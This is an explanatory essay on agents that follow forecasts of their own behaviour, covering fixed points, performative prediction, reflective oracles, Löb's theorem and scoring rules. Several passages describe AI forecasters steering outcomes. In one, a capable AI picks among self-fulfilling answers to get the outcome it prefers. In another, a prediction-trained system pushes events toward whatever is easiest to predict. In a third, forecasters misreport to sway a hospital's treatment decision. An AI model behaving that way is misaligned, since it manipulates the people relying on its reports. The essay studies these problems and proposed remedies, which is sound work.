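# Self-prediction as a strategy: what happens when an agent follows a forecast of its own behaviour

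## What does it mean for an agent to follow a forecast of itself?

An agent uses self-prediction as a strategy when it consults a forecast of its own action and then takes that action. The forecast may come from someone else. For example, a diner asks an old friend what she will order tonight, hears "the fish", and orders the fish. The forecast may also come from the agent's self-model, the part of its beliefs that assigns probabilities to its own actions. Either way, the forecast comes true because the agent follows it. A weather forecast has no such effect on the weather, so it can fail even when nothing interferes. The friend's forecast fails only if something goes wrong before the diner orders, and this is equally true on a night when the fish is bad.

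Agents that follow forecasts of themselves appear in decision theory, game theory and the philosophy of action. In the 1950s, economists studied a closely related problem when they asked whether a published market forecast could be correct if traders read it.

### The rule and its vocabulary

The forecaster is whatever supplies the prediction, whether it is part of the agent or outside it. A follower is an agent whose rule is to do what the forecaster predicts. It takes the predicted action or, if the forecast gives probabilities, chooses its action at random with those probabilities. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) illustrates the simpler case with a story about Bob, who uses a learning machine to decide what to do. The machine can learn a model that always leads Bob to behave as the model predicts, and as long as Bob believes the prediction, his action confirms it.

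A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history the agent may face. A history is everything that has happened to the agent so far. Suppose an agent must turn left or right twice. Its policy needs three entries: what to do at the start, after a left turn, and after a right turn. If the entry for the start is "left", the agent never uses the entry for "after a right turn". Histories that arise under a policy are on-path, and those that never arise are off-path. A follower takes its whole policy from the forecaster, including the off-path entries, but only the on-path entries lead to actions that someone could compare with the forecast.

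A best response is an action or policy that maximises expected payoff (the probability-weighted average payoff), given the agent's beliefs or the other players' strategies. A follower does not search for a best response, though it may happen to choose one.

The last term is the fixed point, which in mathematics is a value that a function returns unchanged. Here it is a forecast that is correct once the agent has reacted to it. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on an online forum, defines it in terms of belief, as a prediction that equals what the predictor believes about the world after making it. If g(p) is the probability that an agent takes some action after hearing the forecast p, then g is the agent's reaction function, and the fixed points are the values of p for which g(p) = p.

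### Two buttons

An agent will press one of two buttons, once. Button L pays 1 and button R pays 10. Beforehand, the forecaster announces p, the probability that the agent will press R. The agent is a follower, so it presses R with probability p.

Its reaction function is therefore the identity function, g(p) = p, so every p is a fixed point. A forecast of 0 makes the follower press L for certain, a forecast of 1 makes it press R for certain, and a forecast of 0.37 makes it press R about 37 times in 100 over many repetitions. Every forecast is therefore correct, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the agent or the buttons.

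The follower's expected payoff is 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, which rises from 1 when p is 0 to 10 when p is 1. Pressing R is the best response whatever the agent believes about itself, because the buttons' payoffs do not depend on anyone's expectations. So a follower that hears p = 0 has a true belief about its own behaviour, acts in line with it, and gets 9 less than it would by pressing R.

The number of fixed points grows when the choice is repeated. If the agent presses twice, its policy has three entries with two possible actions each, which makes eight policies even without randomising. Their total payoffs are 2, 11 or 20, and a follower will carry out whichever of the eight the forecaster announces.

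Something similar happens in real life with self-confidence, as the forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* describes. A person who believes she can improve works at it and improves, while a person who doubts it makes no effort and gets worse, so either belief comes true. The post sensibly advises choosing the most productive of the available beliefs, but that is a different rule from simply following a belief. Without an added rule of this kind, the fixed point an agent reaches depends on where its search for a forecast started and how the search went. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) makes this observation about forecasters that only try to make their forecasts match the outcome.

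### Other agents, same forecaster

A maximiser presses R whatever the forecast is. Its reaction function is flat, g(p) = 1, so its only fixed point is p = 1. A forecaster can be wrong about a maximiser, so it has a reason to find out which button has the higher payoff or how the agent behaves. The correct forecast is also the one that goes with the payoff of 10, but solely because the agent chooses the higher payoff.

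A contrarian tries to prove the forecaster wrong by pressing R when told it will press L, and L when told it will press R, so no forecast of a definite action can be correct. Whether a probabilistic forecast can be correct depends on how the contrarian reacts to it. Let p be the forecast probability that it presses R. If it responds by pressing R with probability 1 − p, there is a fixed point at p = 1/2, where it earns 5.5. If it always presses R when p is at most 1/2 and always presses L when p is higher, there is no fixed point, because its probability of pressing R drops from 1 to 0 without ever equalling p.

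Even when no single forecast would be correct, a forecaster can sometimes be correct on average by choosing between two forecasts at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example with a milder contrarian population. Its members act with a probability 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single number is correct. But suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to decide whether to announce 0.5 or a number very slightly above 0.5. The two errors then cancel, and the average forecast equals the average frequency of the action, although each separate announcement is still off by 0.01.

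Another agent to compare is the one-step improver, which chooses its current action to maximise expected payoff, assuming that its later actions will be the ones its self-model predicts. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent, is of this type. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as replacing planning with an interaction between a model of itself and a model of its environment. When there is only one press, the one-step improver has no later actions to predict, so it presses R, as the maximiser does.

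### Four ways for a forecast to be wrong

When people call a forecast wrong, they usually mean that what it predicted did not happen. If an agent follows a forecast of itself, we have to distinguish that complaint from three others.

The usual complaint about a forecast is that it doesn't match the action, as when the forecast was R and the agent pressed L. This can't happen if the agent follows the forecast exactly. It can happen if the agent only half trusts its forecaster, and presses R with probability p/2 when the forecast probability of R is p. The only fixed point is then p = 0, so the only correct forecast is the one that yields a reward of 1. Any other forecast produces a mismatch, which a comparison of forecasts with actions will reveal.

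A forecast can also predict a worse action than the agent could have taken. In the two-button game, the follower gets 9(1 − p) less on average than the 10 it could have had, and this loss doesn't depend on the forecast's accuracy. A finer measure of accuracy doesn't reveal the loss either. If we score the forecaster by squared error, counting R as 1 and L as 0, its average penalty against a follower is p(1 − p). This penalty is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends, so a definite forecast of L scores as well as a definite forecast of R. Detecting a bad action requires looking at the payoffs, including the payoff of the button the agent didn't press.

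Displacement occurs when the forecast differs from what the agent would have chosen unaided. Suppose an agent would press R nine times in ten without a forecast, for an average of 9.1. If it becomes a follower and hears p = 0.2, its average falls to 2.8, yet the forecasts are correct. Displacement can just as easily raise the average, and a forecast that matches an agent's existing bad habits causes no displacement but doesn't help either. Whether displacement helps or harms, the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't reveal it. Detecting it requires a comparison with how the agent would behave without the forecast, and that behaviour no longer occurs once the agent has heard the forecast.

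Finally, noise may garble the forecast before it reaches the agent. Whether an accuracy check can reveal this depends on whether it uses the forecast as sent or as received. Suppose a faulty line delivers 1 − p in place of p one time in ten. When the forecaster sends 0.9, the follower presses R with an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Comparing the presses with the forecasts as sent will eventually reveal the shortfall, but comparing them with the forecasts as received will show perfect agreement, because the follower acts on the garbled number exactly as it would have acted on the original. If the fault is instead in the forecaster's data, the forecast is already corrupted when it is sent, and neither comparison will reveal the fault.

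Checking accuracy therefore reveals mismatch, and also garbling if someone has kept a clean copy, but not the other problems. This matters because people usually repair a forecaster when they notice a mismatch. King and Mertens, who write on the ethics of self-fulfilling prophecies, attribute the feedback loops these prophecies create to failures of accountability and the accompanying lack of correction.

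Agents that react to forecasts without copying them can show the same gap. In Perdomo's example, the coin-tossing forecaster is accurate on average, yet its squared error is about 0.25, the worst available. Announcing a flat 0 or a flat 1 would be slightly inaccurate, by 0.01, but would cut the squared error to 0.01 because the announcement would push people towards behaving predictably. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) of research on predictions that change what they predict, distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A stable model looks best on the data that its own use has produced, while an optimal model does best once its effect on the data is taken into account. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe. Every forecast given to an agent that follows it is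 stable in this sense.

### Forecasts in public: Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon

The practice of treating a correct forecast as a fixed point comes from economics. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because a forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered this argument for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon answered it for election forecasts in a paper the same year.

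Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them to himself, from public ones, which people hear and react to. Their example is the market for an ordinary commodity. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the published price forecast affects what suppliers expect, and their expectations affect the price at which the market settles. The actual price is therefore a function of the predicted one, and a public prediction is correct if this function returns the same price that was predicted.

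Simon studied the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the predicted winner, and the underdog effect, in which they move towards the predicted loser. In an invented example, a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Because of the underdog effect, each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 lowers the candidate's vote by a fifth of a point. If a pollster publishes 60, the figure that would be correct if kept private, the candidate gets 58. The pollster should publish about 58.3, because the vote then also falls to about 58.3.

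Both papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a number exists. For a single quantity, the argument needs only school calculus. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. If the outcome also varies continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some point in that range. On a graph of outcome against forecast, a curve drawn from the left side of the square to the right without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

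The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. The search can also be computationally hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once people react strongly enough, computing even an approximately stable model is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's is a best response to the others'. Nor does a correct forecast always exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*,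 claimed a correct prediction only for "most" cases of the self-defeating kind. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* rejects Simon's use of Brouwer altogether, on the ground that his proof depends mainly on sociological claims, not mathematical ones. This objection has some merit, because applying the theorem requires an assumption about voters, namely that their reactions form a stable, continuous function.

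None of these difficulties arises for an agent that follows the forecast. Its curve is the diagonal, so any forecast it is given comes true, and the forecaster doesn't need to search for a crossing point or estimate the agent's reaction.

The reason is that the voters and traders of 1954 have purposes of their own. A farmer who reads a price forecast treats it as information about the market when deciding what to plant, and such choices limit which forecasts can come true. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) works out this limit for agents who completely trust a forecast of everyone's behaviour but still choose for themselves. If they are never indifferent between their options, the forecasts that come true are exactly the strict Nash equilibria, in which any player who deviated alone would do worse. In one of its games, the only forecast that comes true is that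 everybody will refuse to cooperate, even though an inaccurate forecast would lead the whole group to success. This limit would not apply to a population of followers, because they would do whatever was forecast, whether that was cooperating or refusing to.

The closest match to a follower in this literature is Palacio-Vera's "tracker", who does whatever he expects most others to do. Bank depositors during a rumour are the standard case. When everyone is a tracker, the reaction function has a slope of 1, there is a continuum of equilibria, and any public prediction comes true if people fully believe it. A follower's reaction function has the same graph. Unlike a follower, though, a tracker responds to a forecast of other people and has good reason to. A depositor who ignores a correct forecast of a run and leaves her money in the bank may lose it, whereas a follower that ignored a forecast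 of L and pressed R would gain 9.

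## If every forecast comes true, what decides which one is made?

If an agent follows whatever forecast it is given, the forecaster can announce any probability and be correct, so correctness can't explain why it announces one probability and not another. The forecast may instead depend on an arbitrary choice built into the forecaster, the order in which the agent searches for proofs about itself, a reward for accuracy, or the agent's own preferences. Of these, only the agent's preferences reflect how much it would gain from each action.

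### An arbitrary choice

If two ordinary programs try to predict each other by running each other, neither ever finishes. Programs also can't always compute their own output in advance. If they could, someone could write a program that computes its output and then returns the opposite.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid both problems with a forecaster that answers some questions at random. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in a single step. The programs in their model can toss coins, and they can ask the oracle questions of one form: does program M output 1 with probability greater than p? M may be any program that eventually stops with an output of 0 or 1, including the program that is asking. An oracle is reflective if it obeys three rules:

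- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random if need be.

The last rule covers the program that does the opposite of its forecast. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would have to return yes, and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would have to return no, and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, which results when the oracle returns yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all programs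 at once.

Suppose the program instead outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. Let x be the probability that the oracle says yes, which is now also the probability that the program outputs 1. If x is above one half, the rules require the oracle to say yes every time, so x must be 1. If x is below one half, the oracle must always say no, so x must be 0. If x is one half, the rules allow either answer, so x can stay at one half. The consistent values are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one holds. If an output of 1 means pressing button R in the two-button game, the expected payoffs for these values are 1, 5.5 and 10 respectively.

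A full follower finds out the whole forecast, not just the answer to one question about it, and draws its action from that forecast. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* explains how a program can do this with yes-or-no questions. The program checks whether the forecast probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then checks 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Meanwhile it generates a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit. It outputs 1 once the number is clearly below the forecast, and 0 once it is clearly above. If the forecast is q, the program outputs 1 with probability q, so every q from 0 to 1 is consistent.

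The oracle must also answer queries about other programs, but this doesn't narrow the range. The same paper shows that if a group of programs query the oracle only about one another, any set of answers about them that satisfies the rules can be extended to a reflective oracle for all programs. A follower queries the oracle only about itself, so for every q there is a reflective oracle under which the follower presses R with probability q. The oracle may also assign any probabilities to the output that a program would give if it never stops and so never produces one. A follower that tried to obtain its forecast by running a copy of itself would be such a program.

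The agent's question determines how much freedom the oracle has. Fallenstein and colleagues also describe an agent that asks about payoffs. The payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that R has a payoff of 1 and L has a payoff of 0.1. A program E outputs 1 with probability one half plus half of R's payoff minus L's, so the probability here is 0.95. The agent asks whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and presses R if the answer is yes. Every reflective oracle must answer yes, so the agent always presses R. Like the program with three consistent values, this agent asks only one question, but its question has only one permissible answer.

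When several such agents play a game, the choice of oracle can again affect what they do, because each agent's payoffs depend on the others' actions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game results from some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers who only need to choose the same side of the road will both keep left under one oracle and both keep right under another.

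Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, warns that a capable AI system that can choose among several self-fulfilling answers might choose the one that leads to the outcome it likes. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. To remove the choice, Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities determined by a rule that people lay down in advance. A set qualifies if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on the set or any subset of it, including the empty set, which amounts to receiving no answer. The system would report the smallest qualifying set, which the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees exists.

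In the worked example, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4 if the founder gets no answer. The smallest set then contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because 0.8 is a tipping point and 0.4 is on the pessimistic side of it. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that must include every self-fulfilling value and gives the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

Both rules are easy to apply to a follower. Suppose the agent would press R with probability 0.9 if it heard no forecast. The smallest set then contains only 0.9, because the agent presses R with that probability whether it hears no forecast or a forecast of 0.9. The smallest-set rule prevents displacement, but it leaves the agent's habits, good or bad, unchanged. The even-handed rule returns every probability from 0 to 1, so the follower needs another rule to choose one.

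### The order of a search for proofs

An agent that knows its own program could try to forecast its behaviour by going through possible proofs until it finds a proof that it will take a certain action. The proofs would be in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, determines what such an agent finds. Let P be any statement, and write □P for "P is provable in the system". If the system proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then by the theorem it also proves P. The system can therefore prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. This is surprising, because one would expect a trustworthy system to prove □P → P for every P.

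Suppose an agent does whatever it first proves it will do. It starts by searching for a proof that it will press L, and presses L if it finds one. It moves on to R only if this search fails. Let P be the statement "the agent presses L", and assume the agent has as much time as it needs.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent checks L first, so it finds the proof.
3. Having found the proof, it presses L, so P is true.
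4. This reasoning uses only facts about the agent's program, so the formal system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves that if P is provable, then P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and presses L.

The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs. If the programmer had listed R first, the agent would have pressed R. But the argument does require the agent to check one action at a time. An agent that searched a single list of all proofs, and acted on the first one to name either button, might find a proof about R before the proof about L. The system can't rule this out in general without proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible for a consistent system of this kind. That agent's choice may depend on the details of the list.

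Few people would build such an agent on purpose, but an agent that tries to get the highest payoff can fall into the same loop. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems agents face when they are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

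Surprisingly, such a proof exists. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0", and suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, it is true. The formal system can also prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

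*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The proof contains no logical error, and further thought won't help the agent, because what it has proved is true. The agent ends up in the same position as a follower that hears a forecast of L.

The agent in this example is biased, because a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what the two bills lead to, then take the better bill. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it looks at short ones first, it takes the $10, because it can quickly prove that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the world gets harder to analyse. If the world pays the same amounts through a complicated mechanism, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

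*Embedded Agency* argues that an agent often can't protect itself by staying a little uncertain about what it will do. If it is 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within that 95 per cent. Uncertainty can also lead an agent to expect absurd consequences from actions it rarely takes. An agent that almost always turns left may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other bad things would follow. If it turns left because of that belief, its reasoning is faulty.

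In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Gurkenglas suggested a more elaborate version of this idea. The agent would always keep a vanishingly small chance of taking each bill, and would disregard any proof that it is certain to take one of them. Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has a twin that runs the same program, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent may disregard proofs about itself, but it can still prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5. It then has contradictory proofs about what taking the $10 would bring. If it falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, so what each proved about the other comes true.

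A bolder remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent takes any action that it has proved it will not take. The spurious proof works only if the system can prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. Under the chicken rule, that proof would make the agent take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to apply the rule. Garrabrant says that, given enough time, an agent with this rule will prove that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it $10. The agent behaves like the contrarian but doesn't cause an error, because a forecaster that works by proof doesn't have to make a forecast.

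Garrabrant objects that the chicken rule comes from work on systems that are closed under deduction, meaning that they contain every consequence of what they prove. A practical theorem prover finds only some of these consequences. It might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5", and the loop could then run through the longer statement without triggering the rule.

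Another commenter, Shmi, finds the rule incoherent. If an agent has correctly worked out that its program takes the $10, it can't then take the $5, and any mismatch would only show that it needs a better way to analyse programs. Vladimir Nesov answers that a program needs an instruction for every result its analysis might return, including results that will never occur, and its programmer can just as easily make it contradict a result as follow it. Nesov's answer shows that the rule is coherent, but an agent that uses the rule can't prove in advance what it will do, so it can't forecast its own behaviour this way.

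### A score for accuracy

People often judge forecasters by a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise. The log score is strictly proper, which means that if forecasts don't influence events, a forecaster maximises its expected score only by reporting what it believes.

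With a follower, the forecast does influence the event. If the forecaster announces p, the follower presses R with probability p, which earns the forecaster ln p, and presses L with probability 1 − p, which earns it ln(1 − p). The expected score is

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expected logarithmic score is minus the entropy of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is about −0.69 when p is 1/2, about −0.33 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. As with squared error, the forecaster does best by making the follower completely predictable, and it scores equally well whether the follower chooses L or R.

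Because the two ends are tied, any extra incentive, however small, can decide between them. Suppose a sponsor pays the forecaster a bonus b whenever the agent presses R. If the forecast didn't influence the agent, this bonus wouldn't disturb honest reporting, because it wouldn't depend on the report. But when the agent follows the forecast, the bonus adds bp to the expected score, so a definite forecast of R earns b while a definite forecast of L earns 0. The sponsor has to know which button is better, though, and someone who wanted the agent to press L could pay a bonus for that instead.

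All this assumes that the forecaster looks for the forecast with the highest score, and not all forecasters do. *Predictors as Agents*, an online post, first argued that an AI system trained only to predict would steer events towards whatever it found easiest to predict. In its example, Alice and Bob are colleagues who suspect each other. If Bob reads a prediction that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If he reads that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The system was supposed to choose whichever outcome was easier to predict.

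The author later retracted the argument. If a system learns by imitating the events it sees, and currently gives one story a 70 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent, it will bring the stories about in those proportions, and the data it then sees will match its forecasts. It may learn to predict the details of each story better, but nothing in this process makes it tell the simpler story more often. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways in which steering could still arise. For example, the system might search for high-scoring predictions, or its developers might train many systems and keep the best-scoring ones.

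Suppose an agent follows the forecast only sometimes, and otherwise presses R with probability 0.7. The only correct forecast is then 0.7, but a forecaster that minimises its expected squared error will announce a different number.

| How often the agent follows | Best-scoring forecast of R | Actual probability of R | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 25% of the time | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.075 |
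| 50% of the time | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 80% of the time | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Always | 0 or 1 | Same as the forecast | 0 |

In the second row, the forecaster exaggerates by 0.075 because this makes the agent slightly more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error by more than the exaggeration adds. The error is 0.205, compared with 0.21 for an honest forecast of 0.7. The forecaster pushes the agent towards R only because the agent already favours R. If the agent pressed R three times in ten when left alone, the forecaster would push it towards L, even though the reward for R would still be ten times as large.

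*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that this is the normal situation. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one correct forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. If people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a correct one, leaving aside forecasts that rule some outcome out completely. The paper also includes simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities and 0.15 away from the correct forecast. (These are straight-line distances between two lists of five probabilities.)

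A better scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. If we know a limit on how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast, we can design a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as accurate as we like. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might gain millions of dollars by being accurate near 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2, and the paper proves that every rule this accurate has a similar defect. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

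Even where such a rule succeeds, it only makes the forecast accurate. If several forecasts would be accurate, the forecaster prefers either the highest or the lowest. In the paper's example of a bank run, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate. Under the log score, a forecaster confined to these three would reject 60 per cent because it leaves the most uncertainty. The other two have the same expected score, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer 10 per cent, which would probably save the bank.

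If an agent nearly follows its forecasts, their accuracy has little to do with what the agent would have done otherwise. Suppose it presses R with a probability one percentage point below the forecast, with a minimum of 0. Then the only correct forecast is 0. If it instead presses R with a probability one point above the forecast, with a maximum of 1, the only correct forecast is 1. A difference of a millionth of a point would have the same effect, so a forecaster that accepts only exactly correct forecasts may end up predicting 0 or 1 because of a bias that nobody would notice.

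One way to stop a forecaster from steering the agent is to have it treat the outcome as given. In each round it announces the probability of R that its last forecast produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast stays unchanged only if it is a fixed point, so performative stability and correctness are the same here. If the agent follows 25 per cent of the time and the first forecast is 1, the next ones are 0.775, 0.719 and 0.705, and they approach 0.7. The forecaster no longer prefers certainty, but if the agent always follows, the forecast never changes, and whoever supplied the first one has determined how likely the agent is to do R.

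In Hudson's approach, the decision maker asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses, instead of asking what it will do, as a follower does. The motivating example is an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No single forecast can be correct for these patients, because a forecast of 70 per cent or less means no extra care and 90 per cent die, while a higher forecast brings extra care and 20 per cent die. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, the closest the forecaster can get to 90 without triggering extra care, and it leads to the higher death rate.

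Suppose the hospital asks for two forecasts instead, one with extra care and one without. A single forecaster still has a reason to lie. If it honestly reports that 20 per cent of patients would die with extra care and 90 per cent without it, the hospital provides the care and the forecaster's expected log score is about −0.50. If it claims that more than 90 per cent would die with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. The forecaster's honest 90 per cent for untreated patients then earns a higher expected score, about −0.33, and nobody can check the lie because no patient receives the extra care. Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for one forecaster if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

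Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each with its own score minus the average score of the others. For each action, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters claim that 95 per cent of patients would die with extra care. If one switches to an honest 20 per cent, the hospital provides the care and 20 per cent die. The honest forecaster's expected score is about −0.50 and the other's is about −2.41, so the honest one leads by 1.91. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment, because that would raise both scores equally.

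Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. The forecasters are honest about that action, though they may still be somewhat inaccurate about the actions it doesn't take. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve the result.

Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks that could gain by influencing the choice became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision maker's payoff levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, overall accuracy improved and the payoff kept rising. The main theorems assume that all forecasters have the same information, and Hudson leaves a more realistic test to future work.

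Joint scoring works because the hospital prefers fewer deaths and acts on that preference. It wouldn't help a follower. Suppose two forecasters are scored against each other by squared error, and the follower presses R with a probability equal to the average of their forecasts. That average is equally far from both forecasts, so the forecasters' expected scores are equal and each expects a net payment of zero, whatever they announce. They no longer have an incentive to push the forecasts towards certainty, but they also have no incentive to forecast a higher probability of R.

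### The agent's own preferences

The agent could also choose, from the forecasts that would come true, the one that is best for it. *FixDT*, an online post whose title is short for "fixed-point decision theory", develops this idea and credits it first to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. It begins with a case from the Harry Potter novels, in which people can reach a hidden railway platform only if they believe that they can walk through a wall. Whether a traveller believes or doubts that she can get through, she will be right, so if she wants to catch the train, she should believe it.

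Under the rule, the agent starts with a reaction function for its own beliefs and must adopt one of that function's fixed points, which the post calls the epistemic constraint. Among the fixed points, it must adopt one with the highest expected payoff, which is the instrumental constraint. The post suggests using a continuous reaction function so that a fixed point always exists.

In the two-button game, every probability is a fixed point for a follower, so the rule selects p = 1 and the agent gets 10. The post suggests that all action could work like this. A robot's motor could turn on with exactly the probability the robot assigns to that event, so the robot's only choices would be choices of belief. Such a robot is a follower whose forecaster chooses forecasts for the robot's benefit.

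Because the epistemic constraint comes first, the rule doesn't always lead to a good action. For the agent that only half trusts its forecaster, the only correct forecast is L, so FixDT yields a payoff of 1. The rule also requires the agent to find the best policy, which is the planning that following a forecast seemed to avoid. If an agent presses a button ten times in a row, its policy has 1,023 entries, and there are about 10 to the power of 308 policies even without randomising. There are clever ways to find the best one without comparing them all, but they are still forms of planning.

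The post's own doubts are about how a robot would learn which parts of the world depend on its beliefs, since it observes only events, never probabilities. Suppose the true reaction function returns p for every p, so the motor turns on with exactly the probability the robot expects. The robot gives half its confidence to this hypothesis and half to a false one, under which the motor turns on with probability p/2. The mixture predicts 3p/4, and its only fixed point is 0, so the robot believes that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so the robot has no reason to lower its confidence in the false one, and 0 remains the only fixed point.

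The prospects are better if a fixed point is attractive, meaning that when a forecast is near it, the outcome is nearer still. Events then favour hypotheses that push the forecast towards that point. If a fixed point is repulsive, the outcome is further away than the forecast, and events favour hypotheses that push the forecast away. However, an attractive point can be a terrible outcome, and a repulsive one can be excellent. The post imagines a news network that reports which banks are likely to fail. The number of bank runs is always about 5 per cent higher than forecast, so the reporters keep honestly raising their forecasts, and the runs keep increasing. The network could tell them to publish figures 10 per cent below their honest estimates, but those figures would no longer be real probabilities, and viewers who noticed could adjust them back up.

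The motor could be built to favour the right action. Suppose it closes a tenth of the gap between the robot's belief and certain success, so that a robot that believes it will take the right action with probability p takes it with probability 0.9p + 0.1. The only fixed point is then 1, and it is attractive. The post takes this suggestion from active inference, a theory in which agents act by fulfilling predictions that lean towards success. It objects that this requires building knowledge of the right action into the motor. With that knowledge, the motor might as well just take the best action, which returns the agent to ordinary decision theory.

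A reviewer of the post sees nothing wrong with settling for attractive fixed points, and sketches how an agent might learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches, each of which can be up or down. It controls one, and the other moves at random with even odds. At first the agent thinks each switch is equally likely to be the one it controls. The controlled switch's probability of being up is more extreme than the agent's belief about it, so a belief slightly above one half leads to a probability well above one half. At the start, the agent can consistently expect a given switch to be up with probability of about 0.32, 0.5 or 0.68. If it settles on 0.68 and that switch does favour "up" while the other looks random, it becomes more confident that it controls the first switch. The beliefs it can consistently hold then move closer to 0 and 1, which gives it more control.

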